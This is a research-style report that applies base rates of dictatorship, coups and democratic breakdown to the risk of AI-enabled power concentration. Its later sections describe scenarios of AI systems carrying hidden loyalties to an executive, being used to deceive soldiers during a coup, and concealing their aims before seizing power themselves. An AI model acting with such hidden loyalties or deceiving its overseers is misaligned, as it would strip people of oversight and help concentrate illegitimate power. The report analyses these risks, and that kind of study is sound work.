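# Reasoning from past dictatorships to the risks of powerful AI

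## What does it mean to reason from past dictatorships to a future technology?

People who worry that artificial intelligence could put great power in a few hands often argue from political history, as do people who think the worry is overblown. They cite how often soldiers or elected leaders have seized a state, how long the resulting dictatorships lasted, how many people they killed, and what rulers gained from earlier inventions. Political scientists and economic historians gathered most of this evidence for purposes unrelated to AI. Since the 2000s, a much smaller number of writers, many of them at non-profit research groups, have used it to draw conclusions about AI.

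One example of such reasoning is that a totalitarian regime equipped with AI should fall on a similar schedule to past ones, because no such regime has lasted much more than seventy or eighty years. A totalitarian regime is a dictatorship that tries to control the whole of social life through ideology, surveillance and terror. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years, and the Soviet Communist Party held power for seventy-four, from 1917 to 1991. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024), a profile published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, states a version of the premise, that totalitarian regimes have all eventually fallen to outside forces, internal resistance or a drift in values. That is slightly too strong, because at least one has yet to end. The Kim family has ruled North Korea, a case the profile also lists, since 1948, and by 2026 it had held power about four years longer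 than the Soviet Communist Party did.

### Counting and explaining

We can forecast from that record by counting or by explaining. Counting means treating past regimes as a sample and measuring how often they fell and how long they took to fall. Explaining means working out what brought each regime down and whether the same cause will be present next time.

In a 2005 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the short life of totalitarianism was "inherent or accidental". If it was inherent, he argued, totalitarianism probably does not belong among global catastrophic risks. If it was luck, and later rulers could learn from their predecessors' failures, totalitarianism is one of the most important of those risks. Counting how long past regimes lasted cannot settle this. Hitler's regime, for example, ended in military defeat, which requires an enemy strong enough to win. A regime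 with no such enemy could not end that way, however many past regimes did.

Counting how often regimes have fallen requires no theory of why they fall, which is useful because such theories are hard to test on a handful of cases. But if the causes change, the old rate no longer predicts what will happen. Statisticians call this a structural break. Most arguments that AI makes dictatorship more dangerous than history suggests are implicitly claims that a structural break is coming.

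The same collapse often fits several explanations. Clare classes the end of the Soviet Union as a case of succession, since it came a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev took office. Caplan also thinks succession is the weak point, but he ties it to foreign competition. He argues that a totalitarian state with rivals must let its future leaders see the outside world or fall behind, and that what they see demoralises them. These two readings lead to different forecasts. A technology that outlives rulers might be enough if the problem is simply that rulers die, but if the problem is what successors learn from abroad, the state would also have to be free of foreign rivals.

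### From a yearly rate to a longer span

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined set of past cases, before anyone considers what is special about the new case. The set is called the reference class, and the base rate depends heavily on which class is chosen. For an AI-equipped dictatorship, the class might be totalitarian regimes, all dictatorships since the Second World War, or every state in history.

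The widest reference class gives a gloomier picture than the lifespans of individual dictatorships do. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's remark that autocracy "has been the default mode for almost everyone in history". Unfree rule can last a very long time even if each regime is short-lived, because a fallen dictatorship is often followed by another.

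The hazard rate is useful for questions about duration. It is the chance that something ends or happens in a given year, provided it has not yet done so. We can roughly estimate it for a class of regimes by dividing the number that ended by the total years that all of them have been in power. Regimes that still stand, such as North Korea, can stay in the sample because their years count toward the total even though they add no ending. The same method works for democracies. The political scientist Treisman (2021) used historical data to estimate the hazard of democratic breakdown in the United States and found it extremely low.

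Turning a yearly rate into a chance over a longer period takes one step. Let r be the hazard rate. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − r)^n. So the chance that the regime ends at some point within n years is:

1 − (1 − r)^n

Suppose r, the yearly chance that a regime ends, is 2 per cent, an invented figure. The chance that it ends within fifty years is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. The yearly chances can't simply be added, because a regime that has already fallen cannot fall again. Over a century the chance of an ending is about 87 per cent, and the chance of lasting a thousand years is about two in a billion.

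Clare uses "stable totalitarianism" for a regime that lasts many millennia or even for ever, which is practically impossible at a constant hazard rate of 2 per cent a year. Anyone who takes the possibility seriously has to hold that technology would greatly lower the hazard rate and keep it low. At 0.1 per cent a year, a regime would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the hazard rate would become, and the historical average alone is little evidence of that.

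The formula also assumes that r is the same every year and for every regime in the class. Suppose half the regimes have a hazard of 4 per cent and the other half cannot fall at all. The average at the start is still 2 per cent, but it declines as the fragile regimes fall and the durable ones remain. About 56 per cent of the class survives fifty years, where the formula predicts 36 per cent. Applying the starting average to a mixed class therefore understates how many regimes last a long time. This is a problem for the seventy-or-eighty-years inference, because the people who worry about AI expect it to produce durable regimes.

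### What counts as a regime, and when it ends

All of this arithmetic requires first deciding what to count. This report uses "autocracy" and "dictatorship" interchangeably to mean a regime whose rulers cannot be removed by free and fair elections. Two widely used datasets divide autocracies differently.

Researchers at V-Dem, an institute that studies democracy, classify each country in each year by how much choice its voters have. In a closed autocracy, citizens cannot choose between parties for the executive or the legislature. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but they are not free and fair. An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections, and a liberal democracy also has working legal and institutional limits on the government. When Clare wrote, V-Dem's researchers rated about half the world's countries as autocratic and about a fifth as closed autocracies.

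The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz instead classify autocracies by who inside them controls policy and appointments. Their main categories are rule by a party, the army, a royal family or a single person, the last of which is called a personalist dictatorship. They also track regimes separately from leaders. One regime can outlive several rulers, and they record a regime's end even when another dictatorship replaces it.

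"Totalitarian" is not a category in either dataset. It describes how far a regime's control reaches, whoever holds the power. For Clare the distinguishing mark is the complete, enforced subservience of the whole population to the state. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, gives a longer list of features:

- a radical official ideology
- a single party, usually under one man
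- a monopoly of the means of persuasion and coercion
- a centrally planned economy
- widespread terror

The entry takes these from older scholarship, including 1965 works by Brzezinski and Aron. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan focuses on what these governments were trying to do. He argues that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to try to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants.

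No standard dataset has a category for totalitarian regimes, so anyone who wants to estimate their hazard rate has to list them by hand and decide when each one stopped being totalitarian. Caplan's examples show how much the second decision can affect the estimate. The Communist Party stayed in power in both the Soviet Union and China, but the Soviet state killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died in 1953, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao died in 1976.

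Five regimes can serve as an illustration: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union, communist China, North Korea and the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia for four years. If a regime lasts as long as its party or ruling group holds power, these five had ruled for a total of 245 years by 2026, and three had ended. That is about a 1.2 per cent chance of ending each year, which gives a new regime a 29 per cent chance of lasting a century. If totalitarian rule instead ended in the Soviet Union with Stalin and in China with Mao, the total falls to 157 years, with four endings. The yearly chance of ending then doubles to about 2.5 per cent, and the chance of lasting a century drops to 8 per cent. Five hand-picked cases are far too few to support either estimate, but the gap between the estimates comes entirely from how we define a regime's end, not from any disagreement about what happened.

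### Power concentration

Much of the recent writing on AI is about power concentration, where a small group makes most of the important decisions for everyone else. This is a broader idea than dictatorship, which is a type of government, because the group could also be a company or a few people inside one.

Definitions of extreme power concentration differ in their exact wording. Hadshar (2025), in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, defines it as a small number of people making all of the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get one's way despite resistance. They then set three conditions for the extreme case: AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire the power, the holders must use it to severely disempower a majority of people,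 and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

By either standard there is no past case. Hadshar points out that no single institution today, not even the most powerful government in the world, makes all the important decisions, so a group that seized that government might still have a long way to go. Stead and Hobbs nevertheless propose historical case studies as one way to judge how likely the different scenarios are, and it is hard to see what else could provide a starting rate. The closest available cases are mostly national dictatorships, and nearly all of those existed alongside other states that could trade with them, take in their refugees or invade them. More data on national dictatorships will not settle whether rates from such cases carry over to a group with no outside rivals.

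### Who brought the argument to AI

This line of work has a short history. Caplan published his chapter on totalitarianism in 2008, in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named "robust totalitarianism" as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Althaus and Baumann shifted the focus from regimes to rulers, and considered what people with the personalities of Hitler, Stalin or Mao might do with advanced AI. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, asked whether the recent spread of democracy would last.

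In October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman published *AGI and Lock-in*. A regime or set of values is locked in when it is entrenched for so long that later generations cannot change it. Clare's profile of stable totalitarianism came out in 2024. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines seizures of power in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters. Hadshar's profile from the same year covers these power grabs along with economic and informational ways of gaining power.

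The same few people appear repeatedly in these sources. Finnveden and Hadshar are each listed twice, Dafoe thanked Garfinkel, Hadshar and Shulman for their input in 2018, and Stead and Hobbs thank Hadshar for comments on earlier versions of their work. Most of the sources are also reports, web profiles or blog posts, which usually do not go through a journal's peer review. That doesn't make them wrong, but agreement among several of these writers about what history implies for AI is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

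## How often do small groups seize power by force, and who has to cooperate?

Coups are the most direct way for a small group to take over a state. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the head of government, and they count it as successful if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days.

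Powell and Thyne define coups narrowly. They started from 14 earlier lists and rejected about 810 alleged coups, most often because they found no evidence of the event, the plot never became an open attempt, or the fighters were rebels from outside the state. They also left out 52 cases in which a leader already in office seized extra powers. Their totals therefore exclude sitting heads of state and private citizens such as company executives, two groups that often appear in writing about AI.

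| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 169 | 87 |
| Americas | 145 | 70 |
| Middle East | 72 | 33 |
| Asia | 59 | 33 |
| Europe | 12 | 4 |

### The trend since the 1960s

Coup attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with 12 successes each in 1963 and 1966. Smaller peaks followed in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Attempts then became much rarer, but Powell and Thyne found that 12 of the 18 attempts since 2003 had succeeded.

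*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a dissertation chapter that uses a later version of Powell and Thyne's data, counts 491 coup attempts since 1950. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, from the same dissertation, gives 245 successful removals from 1950 to 2024. Subtracting the older totals leaves about 34 attempts after 2010, or two to three a year, compared with seven or eight a year before. The subtraction is approximate because Powell and Thyne also revise old entries.

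Africa has gone against the trend since 2020. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* (December 2025) counts 11 successful military takeovers and five failed ones there since 2020. Mali and Burkina Faso had two successful takeovers each, and Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Niger, Sudan, Chad, Madagascar and Gabon had one each. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) also counts 11 successes between 2020 and 2025, using Powell and Thyne's data. That is about 1.8 a year, compared with the continent's average of 1.4 between 1950 and 2010.

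The latest cases, coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and a foiled attempt in Benin, occurred within eight weeks of one another, according to DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025). The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026) traces all three to a mix of long-standing structural conditions, shifting politics and short-term triggers, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent events occurring at a fixed yearly rate.

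The count for 2026 is still provisional. On their data page, Powell and Thyne have tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August and warn that larger updates will soon bring substantial revisions.

Totals vary with the definition of a coup. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. That is almost twice as many successes as in Powell and Thyne's data, largely because the Cline Center also counts events such as sitting leaders seizing extra power.

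*Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced a third dataset, Colpus, which covers coups since the Second World War and records who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and what ties they had to the ruling regime. These details matter when using coups to estimate the risk of dictatorship, because a simple count doesn't distinguish soldiers toppling an elected government from one military ruler replacing another. Ibrahim Traoré, for example, took control of Burkina Faso in September 2022 by overthrowing a fellow officer who had himself come to power in a coup.

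### Why the average misleads for rich democracies

*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* compares the 491 attempts with more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). On average, a country had about a 4 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year and a 2 per cent chance of a successful one.

Hardly any country fits that average. Powell and Thyne found coup attempts in only 94 states by 2010, roughly half of today's total, and some of those states had ten or more. If every country had faced a 4 per cent chance each year, even one independent for only forty years would have had an 80 per cent chance of at least one attempt.

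Coup attempts are rare in rich, long-established democracies. Europe had 12 of the 457 attempts, and some of those were in countries that were far from established democracies, such as the Soviet Union in 1991. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) cites research finding that coups mostly happen in countries that combine elements of democracy and autocracy.

The record is too short to show that the risk of a successful coup in such democracies is zero. Suppose, to use round numbers, that 25 of them each went seventy years without one. That makes 1,750 country-years with no successful coup. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper end of the plausible yearly rate at 3 divided by the number of years observed, which here is about 0.17 per cent. At that rate, a country would have about an 8 per cent chance of a successful coup in fifty years. The true figure is probably much lower, but the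 count alone can't rule out 8 per cent, so the evidence for a lower figure has to come from understanding why coups fail in these countries.

### Why ten soldiers can be enough

The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains coup outcomes in *Seizing Power* (2014), drawing heavily on interviews with coup participants in Ghana. He argues that a coup is closer to a coordination game than to a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the side more officers agree with. In a coordination game, each person's best choice depends on what everyone else does. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so they back whoever they expect to win, even if they would have preferred the other side.

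A simple model of an officer's choice makes this more precise. Let q be the chance, in his estimate, that the coup succeeds. If he joins and it fails, he pays a cost L, such as prison or execution. If he stays loyal and it succeeds, he pays a cost M, such as the end of his career. His expected cost is (1 − q)L if he joins and qM if he stays loyal, so joining is safer when:

q > L / (L + M)

If failed rebels suffer three times as much as defeated loyalists, an officer who only wants to protect himself will join a coup once he thinks it has more than a 75 per cent chance of succeeding. Other officers with similar stakes will switch sides at about the same point. The same army can therefore join the plotters with almost no fighting or crush them within hours, depending on what its members believe early on about the coup's chances.

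This is why plotters rush to the radio station to announce that the coup has already succeeded. They hope that the people who believe them will make it true, a tactic Singh calls "making a fact." Generals can also work through meetings and the chain of command, but junior soldiers usually have no other way to reach the whole army at once.

The theory also explains how very small forces have taken countries. Davidson and colleagues give three examples from the political scientist Erica De Bruin's book on preventing coups:

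- 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba of Gabon.
- 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967.
- Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

Davidson and colleagues date the first example, the Gabon coup, to 1963 and call it successful. But it took place in February 1964, and French troops put M'ba back in office within about two days, so it failed under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule.

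The other two did succeed, but the numbers are easy to misread. Ten soldiers started the coup in Ghana, but thousands of others could have resisted and mostly did not. It helped that the plotters' leader, Jerry Rawlings, was a popular air force officer who had already headed a military government in 1979, and that he announced the takeover on the radio. Davidson and colleagues list several reasons why other troops may stay in their barracks, including fear of bloodshed, apparent popular support, confusion that lasts until it is too late, and inertia.

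These examples also cover only small forces that won. Without knowing how many groups of ten or sixty tried and failed, we can't work out the odds for a group of that size. The examples do show that plotters can sometimes succeed without active support from most of the army, as long as those troops don't act against them.

### When soldiers and officials refuse

The Algiers putsch of April 1961 failed because too many soldiers acted against it. Four retired French generals, led by Maurice Challe, wanted to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. On the night of 21 April, elite paratroopers on their side seized the city, including its radio station, and arrested the government's representative. Several commanders elsewhere in Algeria waited to see which side would win, much as Singh's theory predicts.

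De Gaulle spoke on television and radio on the evening of 23 April, in uniform, and forbade every soldier to carry out the rebels' orders. Conscripts made up much of the army in Algeria, and many of them heard him on transistor radios. The rebels held the radio station in Algiers but could not stop the men from picking up other broadcasts. Many conscripts refused to obey rebel officers. Some sabotaged equipment, and air crews flew transport planes to France so that the rebels could not use them to carry troops to Paris. Challe surrendered within a few days.

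De Gaulle's speech worked on the conscripts in two ways. It told them that helping the generals was illegal, and because each man knew that the others had heard it too, it also lowered everyone's estimate of the rebels' chances. We can add the first effect to the model. Suppose taking part costs a soldier C whatever the outcome, because he thinks it is wrong or unlawful. He then joins only if:

q > (L + C) / (L + M)

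When C is larger than M, the right-hand side is greater than 1, and he won't join even a coup that is certain to succeed. Soldiers who know that many others feel this way will lower their estimates of q and stay loyal for purely selfish reasons. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers respect democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

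It is hard to say how much of the refusal in Algiers was principled. Many conscripts wanted to go home and cared little about keeping Algeria French, so they also had ordinary reasons to side with de Gaulle. The case therefore doesn't prove that soldiers will stand up for the law.

Even when senior officials attempt a coup, the people they rely on may refuse to cooperate. The men who detained Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They held power for three days. Officers of the KGB's own special forces balked at storming the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. According to Powell and Thyne, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia's 1962 coup attempt in Senegal failed because he could not win support throughout the military.

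Plotters also depend on civilians. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin almost unopposed and installed Wolfgang Kapp as head of government. Kapp gave up within a week, after senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank withheld money, and the trade unions called a general strike.

In Niger in August 2026, mutinous soldiers attacked the presidential palace, the airport and the national television station, which stopped broadcasting for a little over an hour, according to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes* (2026). The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) reported that state media put their number at "hundreds of disaffected soldiers". They had far more men than the plotters in Ghana and attacked the sort of targets that plotters should choose according to Singh's theory, yet the regime regained control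 within a day.

allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026) describes Niger as having in effect two armies. General Abdourahamane Tiani, the military ruler, used to command the presidential guard, and since he took power it has received the best equipment and the safest postings. The mutineers were mostly young soldiers from the front line against jihadist groups. The guard's members had little reason to switch sides, because they owed their privileges to the man under attack.

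Tiani also had help from abroad. The guard retook the main airbase with support from Africa Corps, a Russian paramilitary group, whose men used drones and joined the fighting. They were not weighing which Nigerien faction would punish them later. French troops played the same role in Gabon in 1964. Foreign troops have thus long given rulers a way to manage without the cooperation of their own soldiers, but relying on them leaves a ruler dependent on a foreign government that may change its mind.

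### What AI could replace

Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could offer a more reliable substitute that answers only to the person who controls it. They mean systems that outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber offence, which they stress is far beyond what AI could do when they published in April 2025. They describe three routes to seizing power, each of which would affect a different part of the historical rate.

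We can divide that rate in two:

yearly chance of a successful coup = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

The rate of successful seizures is the rate of attempts times the share that succeed, or roughly 4 per cent times one half across all countries since 1950. Since half of attempts succeed, a technology that made every attempt succeed would only double the overall rate if the number of attempts stayed the same. Any larger increase must come from people who would otherwise never have tried. In established democracies, where almost nobody tries, nearly all the added risk would have to come from new attempts.

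**AI loyal to one leader.** An army or government could replace its staff with AI systems trained to put one person's orders first. Unlike human staff, these systems would not worry about losing their careers or having to shoot their comrades, so L and M disappear, and training determines C. This would mainly raise the chance of success for people who already command the systems, such as generals and heads of state. More of them might also try once they saw that they no longer needed to persuade anyone. For a head of state, the relevant history also includes takeovers by elected leaders, which Powell and Thyne do not count.

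Davidson and colleagues suggest that a country could end up with a coup-ready army without anyone openly ordering one. In one of their scenarios, a government buys AI-controlled robots during an international crisis. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. They also point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, so a ruler might not need to automate the whole army.

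An AI system might have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the army or the government while really serving someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely beneficiary would be an executive at a leading AI company, and they worry that AI systems used to build later systems could pass the loyalty on to them. Hidden loyalties would allow more kinds of people to attempt a coup. Company executives have no troops, and Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup excludes attempts by them, so the datasets contain no rate for such attempts.

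Hidden loyalties would also make plots harder to discover. The Cline Center's registry includes 281 conspiracies, which shows that many schemes come to light before anyone acts. Human plotters have to recruit others, and any recruit might inform on them. Fewer people would be in a position to report a plot that relied mostly on software.

**Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives might have far more capable AI than anyone else and use it to plan, to break into other people's systems or to develop weapons with few human workers. Some of these uses would let people without an army try to seize power. Others would mostly affect what soldiers believe. In one scenario, officers gain control of an AI adviser that most of the military relies on and use it to tell everyone that the coup has broad support and is already over. This is what Singh calls "making a fact", done through an AI adviser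 instead of a radio station. It would raise q in the minds of thousands of soldiers without replacing any of them.

The scenario also complicates the wider argument, because if ten soldiers were enough in Ghana, most plotters were not held back by a shortage of obedient soldiers. Keeping everybody else from intervening is harder, and a few loyal robot battalions do not obviously solve that problem. Davidson and colleagues reply that the same methods could also keep other forces out of the way, for example if a head of state can order military AI systems not to intervene. That seems right for a mostly automated army, but while an army is still mostly human, control over information looks more important than control over robots.

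### Reasons to expect less danger

Courts, legislatures, rival companies and separate branches of the armed forces could also use their own AI systems to detect and resist a plot. Davidson and colleagues accept much of this objection. They consider the risk much higher if a single project leads the field, and they recommend giving several independent groups access to the same capabilities. But they still see a serious risk with several comparable companies, because executives or senior officials could exploit their positions.

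In Niger in 2023, Tiani used his position as commander of a separate guard force to depose the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. In 2026, the same guard saved the ruler. A rival centre of power protects a government only while the people in charge of it want to protect it. It also has to react quickly, since many coups are over within hours.

Militaries also test what they deploy, and they have strong reasons not to field weapons that might turn on their own government. Davidson and colleagues agree that armed forces will be cautious, but they expect competition between states, or an actual war, to make them move faster. They also expect hidden loyalties to become hard to detect, although they concede that the deceptive behaviour researchers had trained into AI systems by 2025 was basic and easy to find. How well testing would work therefore depends on whether detection improves as fast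 as concealment, and past coups offer little evidence about that.

Testers can check whether an AI system obeys the law in a clear case, but in a constitutional crisis, different authorities may disagree about which orders are lawful. Someone then has to decide what the right answer is, which isn't a technical problem, and a head of state would have a strong interest in making that decision.

People plotting a coup may also doubt that an AI system would stay loyal to them. It might have hidden aims and turn on them, or a developer might have secretly made it loyal to someone else. On hidden aims, Davidson and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to attempt a coup with systems that are obviously unreliable. They add that a system that concealed its aims could help a coup succeed and later seize power for itself.

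Such doubts should reduce the number of attempts, but probably not to zero. Past plotters went ahead even though they knew their accomplices might betray them, and about half of their attempts failed, often ending in prison or death. Someone willing to accept those odds might well rely on an AI system they could not fully trust.

Several of Davidson and colleagues' proposed safeguards would restore the need for many people to agree. For instance, they suggest that large groups of autonomous weapons should act only on orders that several people have approved, and that militaries should buy their AI from more than one supplier. A later section examines Tom Davidson's separate estimate of the probability of AI-enabled coups, along with other estimates.

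### Asking an AI system to refuse

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, draws on the same history in Claude's constitution, a January 2026 document describing how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic writes that people trying to seize or entrench power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and that this need acts as a check. It worries that AI could remove the check by doing the work of those who would otherwise have to cooperate. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of them and to refuse to help with such attempts, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

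In the model above, this amounts to training a high C into the system. If the training works, it answers the main worry about loyal AI fairly directly, but an AI refusal would differ in several ways from the one in Algiers. The conscripts decided separately, so no single argument or trick could have won them all over. Copies of one AI model share the same training, so they may all refuse if it holds, which no plotter could expect of a human army, or all comply if someone finds a way around it.

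Anthropic also asks Claude for a narrower kind of refusal than that of the conscripts, some of whom sabotaged the rebels' equipment. Claude may openly decline to take part, but it is not supposed to resist the people responsible for it through deception or sabotage. Anthropic sets this limit because nobody can yet verify whether an AI system's judgement is good enough to trust with such methods. The drawback is that when a model refuses, the plotters are still free to look for another one.

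A leader whose orders are refused may well find someone else to carry them out. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do so, but the next official in line carried out the order. A leader who wanted obedient AI could also look elsewhere. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access Claude models, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. The constitution does not bind other developers or a government that trains its own systems, so such a leader would have good reason to choose a supplier without similar rules.

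A model would also have to recognise a coup while it was happening. Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process, remain accountable and are acting openly. These tests are sensible, but Davidson and colleagues note that AI systems often have less information about their situation than a person would and are easier to fool. The conscripts in Algeria could hear the president for themselves on their radios, whereas an AI system might have only the information its operator chose to give it.

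## How often do elected governments become dictatorships?

Democracies can also fall without a coup, when leaders who took office lawfully dismantle the checks on their power. These executive takeovers have become a more common way for democracies to end than coups. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) sorts past breakdowns by cause. In the Polity dataset, which goes back to the early 1800s, sitting leaders caused 49 per cent of breakdowns and coups caused 44 per cent. Among countries that the watchdog Freedom House stopped rating "free" after 1972, the shares are 76 and 23 per cent. Treisman attributes the change mainly to the decline in coups, not to a surge in takeovers.

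### The base rate

Between 2000 and 2018, democracies broke down 22 times by Polity's definition and 40 times by V-Dem's. Roughly 90 democracies existed at any one time under either measure, so each democracy's yearly chance of breaking down was about 1.3 per cent on Polity's count and 2.3 per cent on V-Dem's. Over ten years, that comes to 12 and 21 per cent respectively.

As with coups, few countries face the average risk. Treisman found that most breakdowns (73 per cent in Polity's data and 65 per cent in V-Dem's) happened in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000 per person.

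In the best-known claim about income, Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy in their post-war data had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income was $6,055 a head in 1985 prices. Adjusted only for American inflation, that is about $12,700 in the 2011 prices that Treisman uses. Several richer democracies have failed since. In an earlier article for Good Authority, a political science site, Treisman put the highest income at which a democracy had failed at $22,000. By 2021 he had raised the figure to $26,000 because of Hungary.

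A record like this can only rise as new cases come in, so it is a poor guide to the level above which democracies are safe. It also doesn't show how many country-years of democracy have been observed above that level. To account for those years, we need a model that includes the democracies that survived as well as those that failed.

### Treisman's estimates for rich democracies

Treisman's *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023) is the published version of the work behind the low American hazard mentioned earlier. The 2021 draft sets out the calculation in detail. It uses a survival model, which estimates a hazard rate from how long past democracies lasted and what they were like:

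h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the hazard after t years and h₀(t) is a baseline that can change over time. Each x is a characteristic of the country, such as the logarithm of its income, its growth rate or its number of past breakdowns. The model estimates each b from the historical data. In Polity's data, doubling a country's income cuts the hazard by about a third, other things being equal, and an extra percentage point of growth cuts it by 8 per cent. Longer experience of democracy also lowers the hazard.

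The table gives Treisman's record cases, excluding foreign occupations, and his latest estimates for the United States. The last column applies the yearly figure to fifty years.

| Measure | Richest democracy to fail | Oldest democracy to fail | US hazard per year | US chance over 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polity | Malaysia 2014, $22,000 | Greece 1915, 52 years | 0.04% | 2% |
| V-Dem | Hungary 2018, $26,000 | India 2019, 43 years | 0.07% | 3.4% |
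| Freedom House | Hungary 2018, $26,000 | Not given (data start in 1972) | 0.6% | 26% |
| Lexical Index | Turkey 2018, $19,000 | Venezuela 2008, 51 years | 0.00002% | 0.001% |

All four yearly figures are low, but the highest is 30,000 times the lowest, partly because they measure different events. A country can lose its "free" rating from Freedom House without becoming a dictatorship. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously and puts more weight on comparisons. On Polity's data, Germany's hazard in 1932 was 115 times that of the United States in 2018. No democracy had failed with a hazard as low as that of the United States. Greece in 1949 came closest, at nearly five times the US figure.

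Treisman tested how well this kind of model predicts by fitting a simple version, using only income and the state's administrative capacity, to data up to 1999 and then predicting democratic breakdowns over the next 19 years. The model predicted 22 breakdowns using Polity's data, exactly the number Polity recorded, but only 19 using V-Dem's, which recorded 40. Adding growth and several measures of each democracy's fragility raised the V-Dem prediction to 46, but this is less reassuring because the variables were added after the simpler version failed.

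The model also leaves out political polarisation, because Treisman found no reliable measure with enough coverage. That is a significant gap for the United States. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* lists polarisation among four known threats to democracy, along with conflict over who belongs to the political community, economic inequality and the expansion of executive power.

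Experts who judge the country directly give much higher estimates. In November 2022, experts surveyed for Protect Democracy's *Authoritarian Threat Index* put the chance of American democracy breaking down within four years at 19.2 per cent. That implies about 5 per cent a year, some 75 times Treisman's figure for V-Dem's measure. The experts could consider recent events that Treisman's model ignores, but unlike the model they had no fixed rule tying their answers to past cases.

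The events of 2025 have not settled the matter. On V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, the United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a year. V-Dem's steering committee found a larger one-year drop in only 36 of 25,464 country-years since 1789. V-Dem no longer classes the country as a liberal democracy but still classes it as an electoral democracy, so the event whose probability Treisman estimated has not happened. He had also thought an erosion in the quality of American democracy quite plausible, according to *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, Stanford FSI's summary of a talk he gave. In *Trump’s Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, Gultasli's interview with him during Donald Trump's second term, Treisman said that nobody yet knew whether the country faced an intense challenge that democracy would survive or the start of a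 long decline.

### How a takeover proceeds

In *Backsliding* (2021), the political scientists Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman describe a common path. A polarised electorate brings a would-be autocrat to power, the leader gains control of the legislature, and the legislature then helps weaken the courts, the media and the electoral authorities. Because the steps are small and many are legal, opponents struggle to agree on when to resist.

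Hungary followed this path closely. In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 per cent of the vote but more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes.

1. **Media.** Within a year, Fidesz had set up a new media regulator and chosen all its members.
2. **Courts.** It changed the rules for appointing constitutional judges, enlarged the Constitutional Court and filled the new seats. It also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior ones.
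3. **Electoral rules.** A law passed in 2011 cut parliament from 386 seats to 199 and redrew the districts. In 2014, Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority with about 45 per cent of the vote.
4. **Media ownership.** In 2018, owners friendly to the government handed more than 400 outlets to a single foundation.

V-Dem has classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018, eight years after Orbán took office. He did not need to send troops against parliament. The European Union's top court ruled against Hungary's lower retirement age for judges in November 2012, but by then many of the judges had left the bench.

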